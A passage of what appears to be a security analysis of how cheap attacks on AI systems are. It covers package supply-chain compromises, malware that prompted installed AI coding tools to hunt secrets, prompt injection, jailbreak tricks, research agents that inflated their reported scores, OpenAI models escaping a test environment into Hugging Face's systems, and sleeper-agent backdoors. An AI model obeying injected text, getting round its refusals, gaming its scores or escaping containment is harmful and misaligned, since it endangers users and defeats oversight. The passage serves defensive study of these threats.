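The maintainers of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, and of LiteLLM have published detailed accounts of attacks on their packages. In the table, the Nx entry comes from *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) and the first LiteLLM entry from PyPI. The October time comes from *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), and the download count from *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026).

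| Attack | Way in | Time online | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Flaw in an automated check | About 4 hours | Not stated (about 6 million installs in a normal week) |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Tampered security scanner | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Leaked key that still worked | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | About 49,000 |

The March attack began with Trivy, a program that scans software for security problems. Akamai reports that a group called TeamPCP stole an access token from Trivy's project and used it three weeks later to tamper with the scanner. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest version of Trivy without verifying it. The tampered scanner exposed LiteLLM's publishing token, and the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight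 to PyPI. Both versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets.

Sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's figures imply roughly 780 downloads a minute and FutureSearch's about 1,000, so the two differ mainly on when PyPI blocked the files rather than on the download rate.

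The October attack started in May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file but didn't revoke the key, and in October somebody used it to get into the tool. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the malicious release to three stolen tokens for GitHub, the site where LiteLLM keeps its code. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the release and to approve it.

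This time the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. It stole cloud credentials, passwords saved in browsers and the AI provider keys stored in the gateway's database. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run, which is the first step in LLMjacking. By October 26 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

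### The malware that asked AI for help

The Nx attack took five days from the mistake to the malicious release. The maintainers' advisory, published as OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)*, gives the timeline:

1. On August 21, 2025, the team added an automated check that could run part of an outsider's proposed change as a command. Somebody pointed out the flaw on X about six hours later.
2. The team removed the check the next day, but old branches of the project still contained it.
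3. On August 24 an attacker used an old branch to steal the token for publishing on npm.
4. On August 26 the attacker published the malicious versions.

The attacker needed a GitHub account and a good understanding of GitHub's automation, but no existing role in the project. As in prompt injection, the software treated data from a stranger as a command.

Some victims had never used Nx in their own projects. They had an editor extension that installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so opening the editor was enough to run the malware.

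The malware collected tokens with ordinary code, then prompted any AI coding tools the victim had already installed and paid for (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q) to find more files worth stealing. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that about half of the victims had at least one of these tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default limits on which folders Gemini could read blocked almost a quarter of its searches. Other tools weren't set up properly or searched only the Nx folder.

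The AI tools helped steal data in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz found under 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, compared with over 2,000 in the attack as a whole, so the ordinary code stole far more of them. These results are from August 2025, however, and a more capable tool might search better if it didn't refuse.

### Skills that pass inspection

Attackers placed hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, without stealing anybody's credentials. On February 1, 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on offer, about 12 percent, according to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills*. All but six belonged to one campaign. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that a single account published more than 300 malicious skills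 posing as useful tools for services such as Yahoo Finance.

ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, which uses an AI model to examine what the skill does. ClawHub blocks skills the scan identifies as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and rescans them all daily. OpenClaw acknowledges that a carefully worded prompt injection may still get through.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that remained unblocked between February and May. Two installed software that steals data from Macs. A third included a file so large that scanners might skip it. That skill was still available in mid-May, two months after researchers publicly exposed it. A fourth could make money without stealing passwords, by giving financial advice that sent users to products through the publisher's affiliate links, which the publisher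 could change at any time.

An attacker can also keep the harmful material outside the skill. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* describes 37 skills from one account that relied on outside websites, which ClawHub couldn't clean up. Scanning has made the crudest skills harder to distribute, but an attacker whose account is banned loses little more than the account and its listings.

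### One success, many victims

Most of the cost of these attacks comes before the first victim installs anything, so another 49,000 downloads would have cost the October attacker almost nothing.

Download counts can overstate the number of victims, though, because automated build systems may install the same package many times a day on temporary machines with nothing worth taking. At its normal rate, Nx would have had about 150,000 installs during the attack, but Wiz counted just over 1,700 users whose secrets leaked. The malware published the secrets it collected only where it could use the victim's GitHub account, so more people may have run it without losing data.

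The attacker can't choose who installs the package, so this method is better suited to stealing cloud keys from whoever installs it than to stealing a particular company's price list. The value of the keys depends on what they give access to. In the second phase of the Nx attack, the attacker used stolen tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public, and Wiz found thousands of further credentials in them. The March release of LiteLLM may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, according to *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

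Attackers can also use stolen publishing credentials to carry out their next attack. TeamPCP compromised Trivy, then LiteLLM, and then Telnyx, another Python package. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as each batch of malware steals more credentials.

People usually discover malicious versions of popular packages quickly. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about LiteLLM in March, the first 79 minutes after the upload. But Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware, which started so many copies of itself that it crashed the computer. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. Exposure times are also known only for attacks that somebody noticed.

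Removing the package doesn't disable the keys it has already stolen. More than a day after GitHub took down the data from the Nx attack, almost 90 percent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked. That figure fell to about 5 percent only after GitHub revoked the tokens in bulk.

### Making the attacker work harder

A company can pin its packages by telling the installer to use an exact version instead of the newest. A lock file also records each package's hash, so the installer rejects a substitute with the same version number. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installs in March were unpinned. FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

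Pinning to a label is weaker than pinning to a hash, because anyone who controls the project can point the label at different code. TeamPCP did this to 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub tool. Even a company that pins everything to a hash has to upgrade eventually, so an attacker whose malware stays hidden can wait for the upgrade.

PyPI therefore recommends a cooldown, such as refusing any version less than three days old. That would have kept out all three package attacks in the table. To get past it, an attacker would need malware that went undetected for three days instead of a few hours. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes unless the company makes an exception for them. If everybody waited, fewer early victims would report attacks, and detection would depend more on researchers' scans.

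A signature or provenance record lets users check that a package came from the project's normal release process. The maintainers of Nx could tell that someone had bypassed their process because the fake versions had no provenance record, but npm installed those versions anyway. In October, LiteLLM's own process built and signed the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have found it valid.

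The signature still forced the attacker to take over the release process instead of just uploading a file. So did Trusted Publishing, which LiteLLM had adopted after March and which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones. But Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that a flaw in npm's version exposed more than 1,500 packages. Nx now also requires a person to approve each release with a second login step, which should stop an attacker who has stolen a publishing token but can't also steal the approval.

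Isolation reduces what an attacker can steal. If the company tests new packages on a machine with no valuable keys, malware in them has little to take. The gateway is harder to protect this way because it needs the provider keys to work. The company can at least block it from contacting any server except the AI providers', so that malware can't easily send the keys out. A build machine may need wider access. Many have to reach GitHub, for example, which the Nx malware used to send out the data it stole.

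## Have attacks become cheaper or more expensive?

Getting the best-defended models to break their rules has become more expensive. Most other attacks are still cheap, and breaking into the computers around a model has become much cheaper because AI can now do much of the work. In December 2026, the UK government's testers reported that a leading model, with its safeguards switched off, could take over a well-secured simulated company network for a median cost of $168.

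Better defences make attacks take more work, while AI lowers the price of each hour of work. Suppose a jailbreak used to take an expert ten minutes at $100 an hour, or about $17, and now takes seven hours. If an AI system could do that work for $1 an hour (an invented price), the jailbreak would cost $7, less than half as much as before, despite taking about forty times as much work.

| Route | What defenders have achieved | What AI does for the attacker | Cost to the attacker |
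|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a well-defended model | Expert time up from minutes to hours | Searches for universal jailbreaks | Up, on the most heavily defended subjects |
| Jailbreaking a weakly defended model | Little | Tests combinations of known tricks | Low, at $58 for one model |
| Indirect prompt injection | Success on one attempt down to 0.1 percent for the best model | Practises in advance and adapts | Up for a single blind attempt, low for a persistent attacker |
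| Poisoning | Hashes for some datasets | Searches for wording that plants false memories | No clear trend |
| Distillation | Account bans, hidden reasoning | Writes the copying software, in one alleged case | No clear trend |
| Stealing weights | Unknown, as laboratories don't publish their security levels | Breaks into networks | No public price |
| Stolen keys and open servers | Spending caps, monitoring by providers | Looks for targets | Down, with resold access at about $60 a month |
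| Tampered software | Short-lived publishing tokens, cooldowns | Little so far | No clear trend |

"No clear trend" means that there are no comparable measurements from different years. Costs on those routes may well have changed.

### AI that invents attacks

In most of the automated attacks described so far, AI writes or rewrites the malicious text. *Claudini* (2026) gave AI agents the harder job of improving the algorithms that generate attacks. These algorithms were versions of the gradient search for strings of text that change a model's answer.

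Each agent received a library of more than 30 published methods, their past scores and a program for testing new methods under a fixed computing budget. The agent wrote a new method, read its score and tried again, typically about 100 times. The agents mostly worked alone, though the researchers could step in if one cheated or got stuck.

| Target | Best earlier method | Best method from an agent |
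|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a safeguard classifier | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection | 82% | 100% |

An attack on the classifier succeeded if the classifier labelled a harmful request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats as safe. The agents that beat Meta-SecAlign had developed their methods only on three smaller, unrelated models.

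These attacks are cheap to run. Each attack on the classifier had a budget of 3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A graphics processor that performs 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour (both assumed figures) would complete that many in 17 minutes, for less than a dollar. The agent's search for a better method consisted of 100 trials with a budget of 10¹⁵ operations each. Together, the trials had a third of the budget of one final attack, not counting the cost of running the agent.

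The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. The researchers repeated the search with only one published method in the starting library, though the agents could still use the internet. The score measures how far the target is from producing the attacker's chosen text, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with one method, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.06 and 6.03. Conventional tuning software with the full library also did better than 2.12. Most of the agents' progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings.

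The agents also cheated. After running out of real improvements, Claude began to exceed the length limit on the attack text and to search for random starting points that happened to score well. Its reported score improved, but the attacks did no better on new requests. An attacker who trusted the reported scores could pay for a lot of useless work.

An agent running on Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did about as well as one running on Claude Opus 4.6, so an attacker doesn't need a closed model for this kind of research. The attacker does need the target's weights, because attacks developed on another model carried over on only 15 percent of requests in the test by Ehghaghi and colleagues.

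*Claudini* also cites AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark in which agents try to break published defences for image classifiers. The best agents beat 75 percent of the defences written as exercises but only 21 percent of those from real research. Tests on clean code may therefore overstate how well automated attackers would do against the messier software people use.

### What an AI-run break-in costs

Gateways, document stores and model weights all sit on ordinary computer networks, so cheaper network break-ins would lower the cost of several attack routes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can carry out these break-ins on cyber ranges, simulated networks for attack practice.

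One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 machines. According to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours, although its research paper gives 14. The table combines prices from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* with results from a harder range, Zero Energy. The costs for The Last Ones are for a full run of 100 million tokens, and those for Zero Energy are medians.

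| Range | Model | Cost of a run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Stopped earlier than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | $46 | Got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | Did not finish |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | $429 | Solved in all 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | Solved in all 12 runs |

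Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used the same data in a post estimating that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost around £65. That is the price of an attempt, not necessarily of a successful break-in. At first, £65 paid for an attempt that failed partway through, because no model finished the range until Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. Every run at Zero Energy succeeded, so the $168 figure is the cost of a success as well as an attempt.

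AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the new range had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to take administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they received only that goal. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do in its earlier ranges. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

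GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. Headlines tended to cite its fastest, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, notes that AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that five months is the time it took to build the network, not to break into it. Comparing it with the five-hour run doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

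RAND's amateur attacker has a budget of $1,000, which would pay for five median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested the model without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI applies to the public version, so the amateur would also have to get around those.

### Does money replace skill?

The NCSC argues that more processing time reliably improves results without any extra skill from the attacker, so money is increasingly what limits an attack. According to techtrenches.dev, AISI's researchers found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 percent, with no sign of a plateau. The relationship is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same amount of progress.

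With 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps. A 59 percent improvement from using ten times as many tokens would raise that to about 15.6 steps, at a cost of $85. If each further tenfold increase in tokens also added 5.8 steps, completing all 32 would cost more than $50,000 per run. This extrapolation is rough, but it shows how quickly the cost rises for an attacker who keeps using the same model.

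Better models have made much more difference. With the same 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Mythos Preview finished the range two months later. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore gains most by waiting for the next model, and waiting requires no money or skill.

A good agent wrapper can also make up for a weaker model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. A cheap wrapper then closed the gap, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). The security company Semgrep ran a test of finding software flaws, described by techtrenches.dev, in which the same model cost 62 cents per real flaw with Semgrep's own wrapper and $72.55 with another vendor's. That hundredfold difference is hard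 to ignore, even though Semgrep has an interest in the comparison.

Somebody skilled still has to write the harness, just as somebody had to write the 30 methods in *Claudini*'s library, but one person's skill can now serve many attackers. More of the expertise is needed only once, rather than for each attack, and it often comes from someone other than the attacker. For example, the NCSC describes attackers using frameworks that security professionals originally designed for testing defences (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

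### Where a test range is easier than a real network

Zero Energy had automated security software but no people or AI systems responding to alerts, so a model could set off alerts without anyone stepping in to stop it. The NCSC says that models released before March 2026 usually set off obvious alerts and that an organisation with strong monitoring would probably catch them. The results don't show whether newer models are harder to detect.

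The range was easier in other ways too. Zorz reports that AISI had turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services that should have been closed. The models still had no passwords, but they started out more like attackers who already have a foothold than like complete outsiders. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

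The range was in some ways harder to attack than a real network. It had no employees to trick, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. The models had no internet access and no human to help when they got stuck. AISI calls the results "a floor" for what the models can do.

An accident in July 2026 gave some evidence from a real network. During a hacking evaluation, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the classifiers. techtrenches.dev reports that Hugging Face traced about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's AI security software connected the warning signs but did not alert the staff on call. Hugging Face thought a capable human could have found the same weaknesses,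 and that the models differed in speed and scale.

So real monitoring can fail too, although one incident isn't enough to tell how often. Models also don't always need such sophisticated methods. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during tests that summer, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

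### How long a safeguard is useful

A developer's safeguards can keep a closed model's hacking skills from attackers only until an open-weight model has the same skills. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The estimate rests on 70 hacking exercises and a set of cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on the exercises and almost seven months behind on the ranges.

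OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the same delay applied, an open model with similar hacking skills would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. A safeguard that OpenAI perfected two months after the launch would then be useful for only two to five more months. AISI warns, however, that it can't predict from its estimate whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made from April 2026.

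Attackers also save money when an open model catches up with a closed one. On exercises that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, but AISI got past this by asking again a few times.

Closed models keep improving in the meantime. AISI tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. At the faster rate, a delay of 4 to 7 months would mean open models can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long as the best closed models can. Task length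 is an inexact guide, since some tasks that are quick for humans are hard for models, and some long ones are easy.

Some safeguards don't have this deadline. A defence that stops the company's email assistant from following instructions in a stranger's email remains useful however many open models appear, because it protects the assistant itself. A better open model could help an attacker write a more convincing email, but it wouldn't give them another way into the mailbox.

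### "Attacks are getting harder" and "anyone can do it now"

By three measures, the best-defended commercial models have become harder to attack: experts need more hours to jailbreak them, single prompt injections succeed less often, and refusals on OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests rose from 59 to 91.5 percent. These improvements matter less to an attacker who can choose a weaker model, steal a key or download an open model. They also depend on the attacker staying the same, and Gray Swan's stronger automated attacker succeeded far more often than the earlier one.

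The price of a run on a cyber range doesn't show that anyone can now carry out an attack, though those who say so tend to rely on it. It leaves out the work of the experts who built the test, chose the target, connected the tools and switched off the safeguards. A beginner would have to do all this or buy it, then avoid getting caught and find a use for whatever they stole. In an interview published by the computing society BCS, the British intelligence agency GCHQ said that AI lets more people try to attack systems but that human ability still matters.

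The models also have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 hacking challenges built on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a big improvement in a short time, but an attacker couldn't solve the other 140 just by paying for GPT-6 Astra.

Reports of real attacks support a position between the two views. An earlier NCSC assessment predicted that AI tools would very probably enable more groups to break into systems. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that in early November 2026 experts had still not seen attacks rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made attack frameworks combined with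 cheap open models or illegally resold access. It also said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new.

That pattern suggests that more people are attacking badly protected systems, but it provides little evidence about whether beginners can now defeat good defences. Researchers could test this directly by giving beginners a capable model and measuring how far they get against a monitored network. AISI's December study had no human attackers, so it could not measure how much the models would have helped them.

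## Which attacks do real attackers choose?

Most attackers on record use methods that require no knowledge of machine learning, such as stealing keys, sending malicious links and tampering with packages. The main exception is distillation, which AI companies allegedly carry out on a huge scale. In the table, M means measured or directly observed, E means estimated and U means unknown.

| Route | Access needed | Skill | Money | Time | Reusable? | Least capable attacker known to have done it |
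|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking a well-defended model | Chat or programming interface (M) | Expert (M) | U | About 5 to 7 hours (M) | Until the provider blocks it (M) | Expert testers (M) |
| Jailbreaking a weakly defended model | Chat or programming interface (M) | Little, with a published jailbreak (E) | From $58 in queries (M) | 10 minutes for an expert (M) | Yes (M) | Hobbyists (M) |
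| Indirect prompt injection | Anything the system reads (M) | Good wording, no hacking (E) | Almost nothing per message (E) | U | Often, even on other models (M) | Contest entrants (M) |
| Poisoning training data | A web page that a developer will collect (M) | Some knowledge of model training (E) | $60 for 0.01% of one image dataset (E) | Months or longer (E) | For the life of the model (E) | Researchers (M) |
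| Poisoning a document store or memory | Editing rights, or a link the victim clicks (M) | None, with free tools (M) | Almost nothing (E) | A day or less (E) | Yes, for links (M) | Companies advertising themselves (attempts only, M) |
| Recovering one layer of a model | Programming interface with detailed settings (M) | Machine learning expert (E) | $4 for a small model (M) | U | No (E) | Researchers (M) |
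| Distillation | Thousands of accounts (M) | A team that can train models (E) | Millions of dollars (E) | Weeks to months (M) | Yes, the answers can train several models (E) | AI companies, allegedly (E) |
| Stealing weights | Servers or an insider (E) | Depends on the defences (E) | U | U | Yes, the thief keeps the copy (E) | Nobody confirmed, for a leading closed model (U) |
| Stolen keys and open servers | A leaked key or unprotected server (M) | Basic cloud knowledge to steal, none to buy (E) | About $60 a month to buy (M) | Hours, in one case (M) | Until the owner cancels the key (M) | A student buying access, apparently (E) |
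| Publishing a malicious package or skill | A free account (M) | Some programming (E) | Almost nothing (E) | U | Until the site removes it (M) | Criminals using one account (M) |
| Hijacking a popular package | A stolen token or a flawed release process (M) | Professional (E) | U | Two days from stolen token to release, in one case (M) | Yes, stolen keys can open further packages (M) | A criminal group (M) |

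Price alone doesn't explain which attacks real attackers choose. Recovering a layer of a model for $4 and controlling part of a dataset for $60 are among the cheapest attacks in the table, but only researchers are known to have done either.

### The argument that attackers keep it simple

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that academic research had drifted away from what attackers do. Many papers studied attacks based on gradients, which measure how small changes to an input would affect the model's answer. The team wrote that actual attackers "use simple tactics". They reasoned that any attack will succeed with enough resources, so an attacker picks the one that needs the fewest resources to achieve their goal, and a sensible defender prepares for that one first.

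Apruzzese and colleagues looked for gradient attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found none. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which used machine learning to spot fake login pages. In July 2022 the detector couldn't confidently classify about 9,000 pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers had known for decades. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a MITRE case study of this kind of evasion, reports 25 uses of a restyled company name and 23 of a blurred logo. These tricks got past the component that compares logos, but other parts of the system still caught the pages.

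Fooling one model may not be enough to get spam past Facebook's filter, which has several layers. The first layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn what gets through by sending many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the bottom layer, which few events reach, yet 78 of the 88 relevant research papers considered no other kind of model. The filter's decision depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer can't easily tell what went wrong.

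Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might prefer the third-placed team's method, although submission times don't show how many hours each team worked. Of the 88 papers, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort.

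The evidence has gaps, and the slides for the paper include the admission "we cannot prove it (yet)". The phishing sample, for example, contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. If an attacker had used gradients to build a page that the detector confidently rated as harmless, the experts would never have seen it.

Later studies mostly agree with the argument but add little independent evidence about attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a gradient attack in a real network intrusion, citing Apruzzese and colleagues. It adds that such an attack would be difficult because outsiders can't see inside an intrusion detector and usually can't query it. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* examined image-classifier attacks that need only queries. Research papers had reported success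 rates above 95 percent with fewer than 1,000 queries, but the attacks worked less well on commercial cloud services.

Access and skill are smaller obstacles for attacks on language models. Anyone can query a public chatbot, attackers can compute gradients on an open-weight model, and AI agents can now improve attack algorithms. These obstacles therefore explain less about attackers' choices than they did in 2022. The economic argument still applies, because even an attacker who can compute gradients has no reason to do so if a leaked password is enough.

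### What the 2026 threat reports add

Four techniques made up roughly 90 percent of the attack activity Microsoft observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud, according to the company's summary of its *Digital Defense Report* (Microsoft, 2026). They were malicious link injection (52 percent), jailbreaks (16 percent), abuse of tools and agents (12 percent) and abuse of identities and credentials (10 percent). None of them normally requires machine learning expertise.

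These shares measure activity, not successful attacks or harm. An attacker can send thousands of malicious links for almost nothing, while a single stolen key can cost its owner nearly $1 million. Microsoft's monitoring may also miss some thieves who use valid keys.

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google believes an AI model helped them find the flaw and write the attack. The flaw let them skip the second login step in a popular administration tool, but they still needed a valid username and password. Google also saw hackers try one of the simplest jailbreaks, telling Gemini to act as a security expert to get past its refusals.

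Anthropic's September report describes a group whose methods and targets match those of Russian state espionage. The group got in through phishing, stolen credentials and compromised hotel Wi-Fi. It used Claude to automate much of the work, including rebuilding its malware whenever a security product detected it. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, and at least 25,000 people talked with those profiles in two weeks. The studio didn't need a sophisticated jailbreak because its instructions read like ordinary role-play.

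Most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) involve scams or covert influence operations. The AI Incident Database includes at least one jailbreak with a clear criminal purpose. In *Incident 1016*, people reportedly jailbroke the app builder Lovable to create and host phishing pages.

Much of this material describes people using AI against somebody else, so it is only indirect evidence on the argument. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". If attackers often used advanced machine learning to break models, such a selection should include examples. Apart from distillation, the cases mostly involve familiar methods carried out faster.

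Attackers' own skill may also matter less than it used to. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that high-risk users stood out for orchestration (roughly, how well they coordinated AI across an operation) rather than technical skill. This makes the last column of the table harder to fill in, because a professional-looking attack may come from one person with good AI agents.

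### What each kind of attacker wants

Criminals mostly want money, and stolen keys let them resell access or use it for the next attack. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, who stole AI keys from their targets' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. One of them had ten rented machines download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. A search that large can find usable passwords and keys even if almost every app contains none.

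Criminals may not need to attack the AI system itself. Microsoft found malicious browser extensions that posed as AI assistants and collected people's chat histories. The extensions had nearly 900,000 installs. The chats often contained code and credentials, which a criminal can use without knowing how the chatbot works.

Some attackers steal AI access for reasons other than selling it or breaking into something else. Tech Edition (2025) reports that an operation called Storm-2139 used stolen keys to generate abusive images, for which it also had to get around safety controls.

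Commercial rivals want a model's abilities, so most cheap attacks are useless to them. A jailbreak gives them answers they probably don't want in their training data. One stolen key won't supply millions of answers before somebody cancels it, and a single layer of the model has no obvious commercial value. They need distillation, which is expensive, but they already have the computers and staff to use it. At its peak, Alibaba's alleged campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. TechInformed reports that a smaller campaign against Google's Gemini used over 100,000 prompts, and notes that distillers can work through legitimate access.

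Distillation therefore contradicts the idea that attackers avoid machine learning, but it fits the economic argument behind that idea. The rivals pay for a difficult method because the easy ones don't get them what they want.

States often want secrets, and may care more about staying hidden than about saving money. A cheap reseller can be the worst choice for them because, according to Anthropic, proxy services often save users' conversations without telling them. Even an ordinary commercial service can be a risk. For example, the surveillance data that Moonshot secretly forwarded to Claude came from a user who Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

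Some state-linked users get around access controls for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were civilian science, though some could also have had military uses. Someone who does routine research through a reseller risks much less if the reseller reads their work.

Hobbyists may want entertainment, knowledge or recognition. A hobbyist who wants recognition has to publish their jailbreak, and the provider can then block it. A criminal would rather keep it secret. Most users in Sysdig's early records of stolen access wanted role-play, and a cheap account that might stop working the next week was good enough for that. Such an account would be too unreliable for a spy's long operation or a rival's training programme.

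Asking who would want to attack a system is therefore as useful to a defender as asking how much the attack would cost. The company with the email assistant has little that an AI laboratory would want, but a criminal could sell its price list, the passwords in its mail and the keys stored in its gateway.

### Attacks that nobody notices

LLMjacking is prominent in the record partly because it leaves the victim with an unexplained bill. Other attacks may leave no such obvious sign. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and an agent that follows an injected prompt may still give its user a normal answer. If a false document changes an assistant's advice, employees may assume the model made it up.

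A backdoor can be even harder to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how editing fewer than ten neurons, the computing units inside a model, could give a capable agent a hidden harmful behaviour. Advanced AI agents could detect the edits, but someone has to think to run the check. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and saved copies of models can let an attacker run code on the victim's computer. A company that found such code might record it as an ordinary malware infection and never trace it back to the model.

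How much to infer from an empty record depends on how likely the attack was to become public. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody has poisoned a leading model's training data. If such an attack would become public only 10 percent of the time, the absence of reports should lower that estimate to just 47 percent:

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If the attack would become public 95 percent of the time, the same lack of reports would lower the estimate to about 5 percent. These probabilities are invented. Nobody knows the real chance that a poisoning attack would become public, but it is surely lower than the chance that someone would notice an $82,000 bill.

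Anthropic's 832 accounts cover only people it caught, so the most careful attackers may be missing. Its September report found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except in one distillation case. The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have preferred less protected models, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. No provider can see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

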